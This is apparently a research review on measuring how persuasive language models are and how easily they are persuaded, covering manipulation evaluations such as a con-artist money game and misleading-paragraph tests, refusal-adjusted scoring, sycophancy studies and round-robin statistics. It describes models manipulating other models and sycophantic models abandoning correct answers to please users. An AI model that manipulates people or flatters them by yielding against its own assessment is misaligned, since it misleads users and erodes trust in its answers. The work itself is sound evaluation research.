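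An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found no such advantage for AI. It combined 12 comparisons between models and humans from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Each result was expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. The combined estimate was 0.02, practically zero.

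But the results varied widely between studies, and an estimated 76% of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance (*I*² = 76%). The average of zero is therefore compatible with models winning in some settings and losing in others. No single factor, such as the model or the topic, clearly explained the variation. Several factors together appeared to explain most of it, but 12 comparisons are too few for this to be convincing.

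The meta-analysis and the later experiments are compatible. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 used a single message instead of a conversation, so the model had no chance to answer objections or add claims. For conversations with more recent models, the later experiments are better evidence.

### Seeming persuasive

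Two of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used people's ratings of how effective a message was, not whether it changed their minds. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* how much the choice of outcome can matter. They staged 192 political debates among 13 computer science students and nine systems built on three language models. Crowdworkers then read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine AI systems ranked above every human.

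The researchers also had software pick winners by formal rules, under which a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. The AI systems did substantially worse on this measure, and humans were competitive. Neither ranking measures persuasiveness as a causal effect. The crowdworkers never reported whether their own beliefs had changed. The formal result depends on both persuasiveness and susceptibility to persuasion, because a debater who gives in easily will lose even with strong arguments.

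### Tests that replace the human with a model

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and testing some kinds of manipulation on them would be unethical. Many researchers therefore have a model play the persuadee or judge the arguments. In MakeMePay, a game designed by OpenAI, the model under test plays a con artist who tries to get money from another model. In a test that Dementaviciute and colleagues call False Claim, the model under test writes a misleading paragraph, and another model reads it and answers a factual question. Other tests have no persuadee. In one, a model rewrites a text to make it more persuasive, and a program trained on human judgments scores the result.

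Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine such tests on the same fifteen models, and seven models came first on at least one. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the persuadee in every test that needed one. In three of the original tests, each model had tried to persuade a copy of itself, so a model that was hard to persuade would have looked like a poor persuader even if it argued well.

The tests agreed only weakly on how to rank the models. Across the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Correcting for measurement noise raised the average only to 0.29. Most of the agreement came from the tests ranking the smallest models near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, whose risks concern regulators most, the average correlation was zero.

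Some of the disagreement may arise because the tests measure different kinds of persuasion. Five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, while three tests of manipulation had almost no correlation with one another or with the rest. This split was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tried 18 ways of grouping the tests. Scores also partly reflect general ability. Scores on one persuasion test had a rank correlation of 0.90 with scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and following instructions, so that test may add little information about persuasion beyond what the ordinary tests provide.

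### Ability and willingness

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three tests of manipulation. It often refused to manipulate, and it refused every time in a game where a model has to trick another into saying a secret word. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34.

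Models can also decline without explicitly refusing. In False Claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of defending it, which counted as failed persuasion. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models.

If an attempt that the model declines has no effect, its score is the product of two numbers:

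score = share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempted

GPT-5.6 Sol attempted about 36% of the tasks and succeeded in about 91% of its attempts, which gives a score of about 33% (0.36 × 0.91). A hypothetical model that attempted 80% of the tasks and succeeded in 63% of its attempts would score 50% and rank higher, despite being much less persuasive when it tried.

Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success. A full report would give the share of requests the model doesn't refuse, its success rate on those requests, and the product of the two. The product describes how the released model behaves when someone asks it to manipulate. The success rate is a better guide to what could happen if someone removed the model's safeguards. A refusal limits reach by preventing an attempt at persuasion from reaching anyone, while low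 ability makes each attempt less effective.

The success rate overstates a model's ability when the model declines to defend the most implausible claims, because the claims it does defend are easier. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing models only on tasks that all of them attempted. Developers can reduce it further by testing a model before its final safety training. Neither number measures how often a model tries to persuade people who have only asked it for information.

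### How model persuadees differ from people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares how models and people respond to persuasion, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and mark replies that change their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models read each reply in the role of the poster and judged whether it changed their view.

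The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.08 and 0.18. They were wrong 41–46% of the time, while guessing would be wrong half the time. Another person might also struggle to predict how a particular poster reacted, so a realistic upper limit for kappa is probably well below 1.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted arguments that had failed with people, while GLM-4.7 mostly rejected arguments that had worked, so the same persuader could look strong against one and weak against the other. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new content, whereas models were more likely to accept replies that stayed close to the original post. Assertive language helped with people but made no clear difference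 to models.

Some models playing the persuadee give in to repeated assertion. Moore and colleagues compared five advanced models as persuaders with a simple program that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. When an ordinary model played the persuadee, the program ranked second out of the six. In one case it raised the persuadee's belief that governments should be allowed to censor the internet from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5 barely changed it.

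Moore and colleagues also built a persuadee that keeps an explicit record of several related beliefs and updates them mathematically after each message. Against this persuadee, the repeating program came last. Another model rated the persuadee's conversations about as humanlike as those of real people. But its final beliefs were only slightly closer than an ordinary model's to those of real people who had started from similar beliefs. The design fixes one obvious fault, but there is still little evidence that it responds like a person.

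Simulated people may be just as misleading about how claims spread from person to person. Choi and colleagues gave models the profiles of real survey participants and asked them to answer as those people would. The models' answers correlated modestly with the real ones, but they exaggerated the link between believing a false claim and sharing it. Information about whom each person talked to had little effect on the models' answers. A simulation that used such models to estimate reach could therefore misjudge both how much people share a claim and the path it takes.

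Tests with model persuadees measure how well one model persuades another. That matters in multi-agent systems, and [experiments in which models fill both roles](#) study it directly. Claims about influence on people need evidence from people. Repeating a test with a second model persuadee is not enough, because both models can make the same mistake. When Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two tests this way, the rankings stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83, but Chen and colleagues found that models agree with one another considerably more than they agree with people.

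### Arguing for what the model already believes

A model may be less persuasive when it argues for a claim it would reject. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another, and a fifth model chose the winner. All four did better when defending the view they had expressed earlier.

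The quality of their arguments does not seem to explain this. When another model compared individual arguments without knowing which view the debater held, it rated those against that view as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions could explain the result instead. In debates where both sides argued at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time on average, even as the debaters changed. If the debaters and the judge tended to share opinions, a debater defending its own view would usually have been defending the judge's view too. No humans judged the debates, so the advantage may not carry over to persuading people.

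If the effect is real, a model's susceptibility to persuasion is connected to its persuasiveness, and a model that accepts a false claim would also become better at spreading it. Researchers could test this by changing a model's answer with new evidence, having it argue for the new answer, and comparing its success with that of an identical model that had not seen the evidence.

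## Measuring susceptibility and telling it apart from justified changes of mind

Researchers measure susceptibility by comparing a persuadee's answer after a message with the answer it would have given without the message. With a language model, they can come close to observing both answers by running the same conversation with and without the message, since no memory carries over between runs.

A changed answer does not prove that a model is susceptible to bad arguments. The model might have changed its answer even without the argument, gone along with the user without accepting the claim, or had a good reason to change.

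### Answers that change on their own

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) had 20 model set-ups decide appeal cases as a judge would. When they decided a case repeatedly without being given any arguments, they gave their usual verdict between 71% and 97% of the time, depending on the set-up. With the least consistent set-up, an argument could seem to change many verdicts without having any effect.

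Researchers can correct for this by asking again with no message and subtracting how often the answer changes anyway. The correction can be large. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked three models for their views on 56 controversial topics, argued for the opposite view, asked eight unrelated questions, and checked whether the new view had lasted. Llama 3.1 8B changed its view and kept the new one in 66–81% of trials, depending on the persuasion tactic, but also in 87% of baseline trials, which used no tactic. For GPT-4.1 nano, the figures were 63–69% with a tactic and 52% without, so the tactics account for only 12–18 points.

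A less obvious problem arises when a model's first answer is one it rarely gives. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten and a researcher happens to record a wrong answer, the model will probably answer correctly next time, and the researcher will attribute the change to whatever message came in between. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that when a conversation contained an answer the model rarely gave, almost any comment from the user made it return to its usual one. Researchers can limit the problem by asking the first question many times or by screening the questions. For example, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that the model still answers correctly after the answer options swap places.

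### Agreement without belief

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user seems to want. It can look like persuasion, but a sycophantic model may say it agrees without changing its other answers or actions. The simplest test is to object without giving a reason. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an older experiment in which the question "are you sure?" flipped an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed 4–11% of answers, while asserting a false answer changed 15–34%.

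Objecting to an answer and proposing another one have different effects. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) varied the two separately in tests of several open models on short factual questions. Saying "I think that's wrong" made correct answers less stable but corrected almost no wrong ones. Models mostly changed their answers when the user supplied one, whether it was right or wrong, and also telling the model it was mistaken made little difference.

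Models also differ in which of the two kinds of pushback sways them more. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations about 240 moral dilemmas with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with and without a single line of pushback from the user. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback had an average correlation of about zero. The rankings agreed more when the models had to answer yes or no, so the answer format can also affect which model looks sycophantic.

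Some evidence suggests that models can give in without accepting the new answer. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether its own latest answer was true. When a user had talked it out of a correct answer, the probability it gave to "true" fell by 0.85 on average, which suggests that it was repeating an answer it still rated as false. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* also cites work that traced sycophancy to a late stage of processing, where the model overrides a correct answer it has already represented internally. Neither result provides a general test for belief. Tran compared four measures of confidence on the same conversations, and they often moved in different directions.

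Suttle and Lillis separated the effect of the argument from that of the social setting more directly. They recorded each model's verdict without arguments, then presented an argument for the other side, either in a new conversation that did not mention the verdict or as a user's reply to it. Four set-ups of Anthropic's Claude models changed their verdict in 11–44% of trials in the new conversation and in 55–88% when the argument was a reply. Most of the change after a reply therefore seems to come from the exchange with the user. Two set-ups of GPT-5.1 changed their verdict less often when the argument was a reply (6–11%) than in the new conversation (17–19%), perhaps because seeing their own earlier answer made them stick to it.

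### Good and bad reasons to change

Research on sycophancy often uses only the correct answer to distinguish harmful susceptibility from justified updating, which is a change of belief based on good evidence or argument. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong under pressure "regressive sycophancy" and a change from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy", and notes that the second is not clearly an error.

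A change of mind is not justified just because the new answer is right. A model that always agrees with the user will be right whenever the user is. A model can also have a fairly good reason to accept a false claim if the evidence for it looks sound. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found that rebuttals with citations caused the highest rate of changes from right to wrong, while simple rebuttals caused the highest rate of changes from wrong to right.

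A model's written working sometimes shows why it changed its answer. Huang and Zhang gave six models an arithmetic task that involved tracking two numbers through repeated steps. Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 15% of its replies. Under most of the polite forms of pushback it did so in 70–91%, and the great majority of those replies ended with the right answer. After a user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any work, and it gave up right answers 17 points more often than wrong ones. Counting changed answers alone would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

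A model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score on any test that only presents arguments for false claims, but nobody can correct it when it is wrong. Suttle and Lillis describe the same tension in judging. Judges who can't be persuaded have not given the parties a fair hearing, but if they are persuaded too easily, the better advocate decides the case.

### A test with controls

A test of susceptibility should start by asking each question several times, to find out which ones the model reliably gets right and which it reliably gets wrong. Each later step starts from a fresh copy of the same conversation.

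| Step | Comparison | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with no message | The first answer | Random variation and the effect of being asked twice |
| Disagree without giving a reason | Asking again | Yielding to disapproval |
| Argue for a false claim when the model was right | Asking again | Harmful susceptibility |
| Argue for a true claim when the model was wrong | Asking again about the same questions | Openness to correction |
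| Present the argument in a fresh context and ask neutrally | The same argument as a user's reply | The effect of the earlier exchange |
| Set a task that depends on the belief | The same task without the argument | Whether the change affects behavior |

Comparing the argument for a false claim with bare disagreement also shows how much the argument adds to the pressure. Because models respond strongly to a supplied answer, a thorough test would add a step where the user states the false answer without arguing for it. Otherwise, a model that copies any answer it sees will appear to have been persuaded by the argument.

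The fresh context has to contain the argument, for instance as a third-party document. An empty conversation would only return the model to its starting point, because the exchange did not change its weights. Tran started a new chat and asked Qwen2.5-7B 81 questions it had already answered wrongly twice, and it got them all wrong again. Supplying the correct answer in the original conversation corrected 75–95% of them, depending on the wording.

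Researchers can also detect deference to the user by changing who supplies the evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models evidence for the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. The share of errors the models corrected was 7–15 percentage points lower when the evidence was presented as the user's opinion. Models that yield to a user's pressure therefore do not necessarily give extra weight to a user's evidence.

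### Two scores

Researchers can summarize the results with two scores:

harmful susceptibility = *F* − *N*

discrimination = *T* − *F*

*F* is the share of false claims the model adopts after an argument, *N* is the share of the same claims it adopts when asked again with no message, and *T* is the share of true corrections it adopts.

Suppose model X adopts 10% of false claims and 15% of true corrections, while model Y adopts 30% and 90%. If both adopt 2% of the false claims without seeing a message, harmful susceptibility is 8 points for X and 28 for Y. Discrimination, the gap between the two adoption rates, is 5 points for X and 60 for Y. X therefore resists persuasion more, but Y is much better at distinguishing true corrections from false claims.

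Neither score is enough by itself. A model that never changes its mind scores zero on both discrimination and harmful susceptibility. A model that accepts everything also scores zero on discrimination, but very high on harmful susceptibility. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) likewise found that a model that is willing to update does not necessarily update selectively.

Which model is better depends on the arguments it will meet. Out of 100 arguments for true corrections and 100 for false claims, Y accepts 75 more of the true corrections than X and 20 more of the false claims. If accepting a false claim does as much harm as accepting a true one does good, Y is better unless more than about 79% of the arguments are for false claims. If accepting a false claim does ten times as much harm, that threshold falls to about 27%. An attacker who can choose what to argue for could push the share of false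 claims close to 100%, which would make X the safer model.

Ma and colleagues measured something close to the two halves of the discrimination score. To apply pressure, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask "Are you sure?" To offer a correction, they supplied the reference note. These are averages over four sets of questions:

| Model | Dropped a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer given evidence | Difference (points) |
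|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | +36.6 |

Both Llama models gave in to unsupported suggestions more often than they accepted supported corrections, even though providing evidence only for the true answers should have favored the models. Ma and colleagues also found that training models to resist pressure often made them less likely to accept evidence.

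In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four open models the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons. One of the four, Gemma 2 9B, came close to the model that never changes its mind. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, Gemma abandoned 18% of its correct answers, compared with 96% for Qwen2.5 7B. When all six gave the right answer, Gemma corrected 5% of its errors, compared with 98% for Qwen. Gemma also changed 9% of its answers when every peer said they were unsure, so some of the 18% may have been unrelated to the answer the peers gave.

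Discrimination scores can still mislead if the two sets of questions differ. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, which may limit how much a correction can help. The model's confidence also matters. In Huang and Zhang's moral dilemmas, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model's own answers were divided than when they were unanimous. A fair comparison would match the true and false claims on the model's initial confidence and on the quality of the arguments. Researchers should also subtract from *T* the rate at which the model corrects itself when asked again.

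### Resistance over several turns

A test that uses only one message may not detect a model that gives in slowly. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) argued with six models for up to four turns per question, using misleading messages written by GPT-4o that relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions, all of which GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence.

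After each message, they asked a separate yes-or-no question and left it out of the later conversation. This meant they didn't have to interpret a long reply in which a model might reject an argument while shifting its position, and the model couldn't see its earlier test answers. But the persuasive messages were still in the context, so a model could have been complying with the user here too.

Their robustness score is 100% minus the share of questions on which a model moved from a right answer to a wrong one within four turns. The averages across the four kinds of appeal were:

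| Model | General facts | Medical questions | Hate speech judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen's 7B model was more robust than the version with ten times as many parameters on two of the three topics. All six models gave in more often on medical questions than on general facts, so a score from one topic would be a poor guide to another. These are older models, and the study did not include the most advanced ones of the time.

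The models also differed in how quickly they changed position. Llama 3.2 3B made 82.5% of its changes after the first message, while GPT-4o mini often kept its position through all four turns. A one-message test would capture most of Llama's susceptibility but could understate it for models that change more slowly.

Measuring can also change the result. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence with each answer, robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and topic. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on hate speech dropped from 61% to 5%.

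The robustness score cannot separate harmful susceptibility from instability, because it doesn't subtract the rate at which answers change with no message. Questions that a model got wrong from the start also raise its score, since it had no right answer to abandon. Because every message argued for a false answer, the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o mini would also have resisted arguments for true ones.

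### When nobody knows the right answer

Many arguments concern questions without an agreed answer, so researchers can't sort the resulting changes of mind into right and wrong. Suttle and Lillis chose 15 such cases, all appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. In each trial, a model acting as judge read the facts and one argument per side, each from a different model, and chose a winner.

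Since each advocate model argued for either side at random, a judge that ignored the arguments should have picked each advocate about half the time. Suttle and Lillis defined persuadability as the distance from that result:

*p* = |*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| / 2*n*

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two advocates' wins in *n* trials. The maximum value of *p* is 0.5, and if one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, *p* is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, *p* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the 20 set-ups, so the more successful advocate in a pair won about 58–70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

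OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, run with minimal reasoning, had the lowest score, but this probably did not reflect sound independent judgment. Reversing the order of the two sides changed its verdict in 58% of trials. When given only an argument against its earlier verdict, it changed that verdict in about 80% of trials. It seems to have been unable to tell which of two competing arguments was better, and so chose almost at random. The results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are better evidence of firmness, because it changed its verdict in only 11% of trials when the order was reversed and in 7–11% when given one opposing argument.

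Persuadability in this sense can also be desirable, if the stronger advocate wins by raising better legal points. Suttle and Lillis found slight evidence for this. In all eight matchups, advocates that had seen a summary of the real case's arguments beat copies of themselves that had not, though by small margins.

### From stated belief to behavior

A model might state a new belief and then act as before. Jeong and colleagues tested whether persuasion on one topic affects an agent's later work on an unrelated task. For example, an agent might read an argument about privacy or Mars colonization and then write code or research how to quit smoking. Some agents first read a persuasive argument, some had a neutral conversation of matching length, and others started the task immediately. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano.

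Agents that heard an argument spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more websites than agents that had the neutral conversation. On coding tasks, they finished in about half the time and made larger revisions. Results from the agents that went straight to the task complicate this comparison.

| Average time per task | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|
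| Web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Writing code | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

On both tasks, agents that heard an argument behaved more like agents that had no conversation than like agents that had a neutral one, so the differences may be due as much to the neutral conversation as to persuasion. Persuasive arguments also increased web activity whether or not the agent changed its stated view, which suggests that a change of belief was not the cause.

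Susceptibility also did not reliably predict how much an agent's behavior shifted, but this doesn't show that it is irrelevant to behavior. The researchers' measure of susceptibility included changes of view that would have happened without persuasion, which could hide a relationship. More importantly, they deliberately chose tasks that did not depend on the belief, and there is little reason for an agent's opinion about Mars to affect how it researches smoking.

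A direct test would use a task in which the belief matters. For instance, after reading the false hospital note about cold milk, an assistant could plan meals for a patient with a bleeding gullet, without anyone asking whether milk helps. If it recommends milk more often than an identical assistant that read the note without the false sentence, the claim has affected its behavior as well as its answers.

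## Estimating both traits from the same set of conversations

If model A shifts model B's belief by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a single conversation, A may be a strong persuader or B may be easy to persuade. Measuring the shift more precisely will not show which. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the persuader's score as the share of questions on which the listener adopts a false answer, and the listener's resistance as one minus that share. A persuader that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.7, and its listener scores 0.3. Because both scores come from one measurement, they can separate the two models' traits only if each model is also paired with other models.

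In a crossed design, every persuader meets every persuadee. The Facebook experiment had to randomize notifications because people choose their own friends, but researchers testing language models can assign all the pairings. If the same models fill both roles, the design is a round robin.

### The additive model

The simplest statistical model for a crossed experiment adds up separate contributions:

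y<sub>ijr</sub> = μ + a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + g<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ijr</sub>

Here y<sub>ijr</sub> is the belief shift of persuadee *j* in its *r*th conversation with persuader *i*, after subtracting the shift that occurs with no message. The overall mean is μ. The persuader effect a<sub>i</sub> is how far *i* is above or below the average persuader, and the persuadee effect b<sub>j</sub> is how far *j* is above or below the average persuadee. The pair effect g<sub>ij</sub> is the effect specific to *i* persuading *j*, and ε<sub>ijr</sub> is noise that varies from one conversation to the next.

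The data don't determine the zero point of either set of effects. Adding 0.1 to every persuader effect and subtracting 0.1 from every persuadee effect leaves all the predictions the same. Researchers usually solve this by making each set of effects average zero. A model's persuasiveness is then μ + a<sub>i</sub>, and its susceptibility is μ + b<sub>i</sub>.

### A worked example

Suppose three models try to persuade one another and copies of themselves, with these invented average shifts:

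| Persuader | Shift in A | Shift in B | Shift in C | Persuader's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Persuadee's average** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The overall mean is 0.4. Subtracting it from the row averages gives persuader effects of −0.1 for A, 0 for B and +0.1 for C. The column averages give persuadee effects of +0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. So A is the weakest persuader and the easiest to persuade, and C is the opposite.

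Without pair effects, A would move its own copy by 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5. The actual shift is 0.6, so the pair effect is +0.1. B also moves its own copy by 0.1 more than expected, while A and B each move the other by 0.1 less. The other five results match the additive prediction exactly.

Each part's share of the variance shows how much it matters. The squared distances of all the results from 0.4 add up to 0.34. The persuader effects account for 3 × (0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) = 0.06, because each one applies to three results. The persuadee effects account for 3 × (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) = 0.24, and the four pair effects for 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. The variance is therefore about 18% persuader, 71% persuadee and 12% pair.

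These shares describe differences among the models in the table. If all three persuaders were equally strong, the persuader share would be zero, even if each changed many answers.

### What goes wrong without crossing

C moves all three persuadees further than A does. But suppose a researcher tests A only on a copy of A, and C only on a copy of C. The shifts are then 0.6 and 0.3, which makes A look twice as persuasive as C. A scores higher in this test because A is easier to persuade than C.

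The same confusion can affect whole families of models. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data* (2026), a paper on ties between people in households, points out that separate household effects for the two roles can be estimated only if some ties run between households. Likewise, if OpenAI's models talk only to one another and Meta's models do the same, the results can't show whether one company's models are generally better persuaders or just have more persuadable partners.

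Researchers can avoid this without testing every possible pair. In the example, they could add one test in which A tries to persuade C. C would shift by 0.1, compared with 0.3 when its own copy persuades it, which correctly suggests that C is the stronger persuader. But a comparison based on one shared persuadee includes any pair effects. C's lead over A is 0.1 when A is the persuadee, 0.3 when B is, and 0.2 on average across all three.

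*A Dyadic IRT Model* (Gin, Sim and colleagues, 2019) describes the round robin and a smaller alternative, the block design, in which each member of one group meets every member of another group but nobody in its own. With 20 models, a round robin needs 380 combinations of persuader and persuadee, not counting models paired with copies of themselves, while two blocks of ten need 200. However, models in different blocks never face the same persuadee, so comparing their persuasiveness requires assuming that the blocks are equally susceptible on average.

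### The social relations model

In a round robin, row A and column A of the table represent the same model, but an ordinary analysis treats them as unrelated. The social relations model, which psychologists developed to study how people see and treat one another, keeps the additive equation and adds two correlations. The first is between a language model's persuader effect and its persuadee effect, which researchers can use to test whether models that persuade well also tend to be hard to persuade. The second is between the two pair effects for any two models, such as A's specific effect on B and B's specific effect on A.

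*Additive and multiplicative effects network models* (Hoff, 2018) shows how to estimate these quantities from the data. When one persuader argues with two persuadees, the two shifts share only the persuader's effect, so the covariance between such shifts measures how much persuaders differ. Similarly, the covariance between shifts in one persuadee under two persuaders measures how much persuadees differ in susceptibility. To estimate the correlation between the two traits, researchers compare the shifts a model causes in other models with the shifts they cause in it. In Hoff's example of trade among 30 countries in 1990, countries that exported more than average also tended to import more than average.

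A positive correlation would mean that more persuasive models tend to be easier to persuade, and a negative one that they tend to be harder to persuade. The correlation in the worked example is exactly −1, but its three models are invented, so it isn't evidence about real ones. Even with fifteen models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, according to Dementaviciute and colleagues, so an estimate of −0.4 would be weak evidence that more persuasive models are harder to persuade.

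Each model also has to fill both roles. Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019), in *Tutorial*, give the example of contest judges who rate participants but are never rated by them. Such data can show that some judges are generous and some participants are impressive, but not whether generous judges would impress other people.

Estimated effects vary more than true effects because each estimate averages over a limited number of partners and so includes some of their pair effects. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives an example with six people in which the variance of the estimated effects for one role is 1.772. When Kenny treats the same data as groups of four, the variance rises to 2.112. Subtracting the part that comes from pair effects gives 1.306 in both cases.

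The worked example needs a similar correction if A, B and C are a sample of models in general. The variance of the pair effects is 0.01 (0.04 divided by 4, the number of values free to vary). Averaging over three partners leaves a third of that, 0.0033, in the variances of the persuader and persuadee effects. Subtracting it lowers the persuader variance from 0.01 to 0.0067 and the persuadee variance from 0.04 to 0.0367. The split becomes about 12.5% persuader, 69% persuadee and 19% pair. This simple correction ignores any correlation between the two directions of a pair.

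When models barely differ on a trait, the corrected variance can be negative, and researchers usually treat it as zero. Kenny suggests calculating the correlation between the two roles only if each explains at least 10% of the total variance.

### Copies of the same model

People in a round robin do not rate themselves, but a language model can argue with a copy of itself. Including these conversations is reasonable if the copy behaves like any other partner. If a model finds its own style especially convincing, including them raises the estimates of both its persuasiveness and its susceptibility, which makes the two traits look more positively correlated than they are.

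Leaving copies out creates a different problem. In the worked example, A's average as a persuader falls to 0.15 and C's rises to 0.6, so C suddenly looks four times as persuasive. A no longer gets credit for moving A, the easiest persuadee, while C no longer has to face C, the hardest. Researchers can correct for this by taking each model's own susceptibility into account. The standard formula, which appears in *ARRMA*, a paper on how people respond to one another, is:

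a<sub>i</sub> = [(n − 1)² / n(n − 2)] × R<sub>i</sub> + [(n − 1) / n(n − 2)] × K<sub>i</sub> − [(n − 1) / (n − 2)] × M

Here *n* is the number of models, R<sub>i</sub> and K<sub>i</sub> are the model's averages as a persuader and as a persuadee, and M is the overall mean, all excluding conversations between a model and its own copy. A's effect is (4/3 × 0.15) + (2/3 × 0.6) − (2 × 0.367), or about −0.13, and C's is +0.17. The gap between them shrinks from 0.45 to 0.30. It is still larger than the original 0.20 because the data no longer include A's unusually strong effect on its own copy.

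Pairs of copies can also differ from other pairs in the questions they discuss. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), language models classified short texts and then reconsidered after seeing another model's opposing answer. Two copies of a model could disagree only on texts that the model had classified both ways in repeated runs. A model's results with its own copy therefore came entirely from texts on which it was already inconsistent, while its results with other models also included texts it had always classified the same way.

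### What repeated conversations add

One result per pair is not enough to distinguish a pair effect from noise. If A did unusually badly against B, the two may be a poor match, or A may have happened to write a weak argument. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) make this point about people's ratings of one another in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, and it applies equally to models.

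Repeating each pairing shows how much results vary when the models stay the same. Suppose the results of single conversations in the worked example have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their pair's true average. If each number in the table is an average of ten conversations, noise would contribute a variance of 0.3²/10 = 0.009, which is nearly all of the apparent pair variance of 0.01. With 100 conversations per pair, noise would contribute 0.0009, and about nine-tenths of the pair variance would be real.

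Running the same argument about the same claim many times averages out the randomness in the models' wording, but it provides no information about other claims. Laustsen and colleagues repeated each step ten times for every text and also used thousands of texts.

A fuller model includes a separate term for the claim under discussion. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) does this for networks of language-model agents. It estimates how much of the variance in an agent's influence on its neighbors comes from the agent, how much from the claim, and how much from the particular network. If the agent's share is near zero, agents are largely interchangeable in their influence, and ranking them by it would be pointless.

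### Yes-or-no outcomes

The additive model fits poorly when the outcome is whether the persuadee gives in, because it can predict success rates above 100%. For example, if the average success rate is 50%, a strong persuader adds 30 points, and an easy persuadee adds another 30, the model predicts a success rate of 110%.

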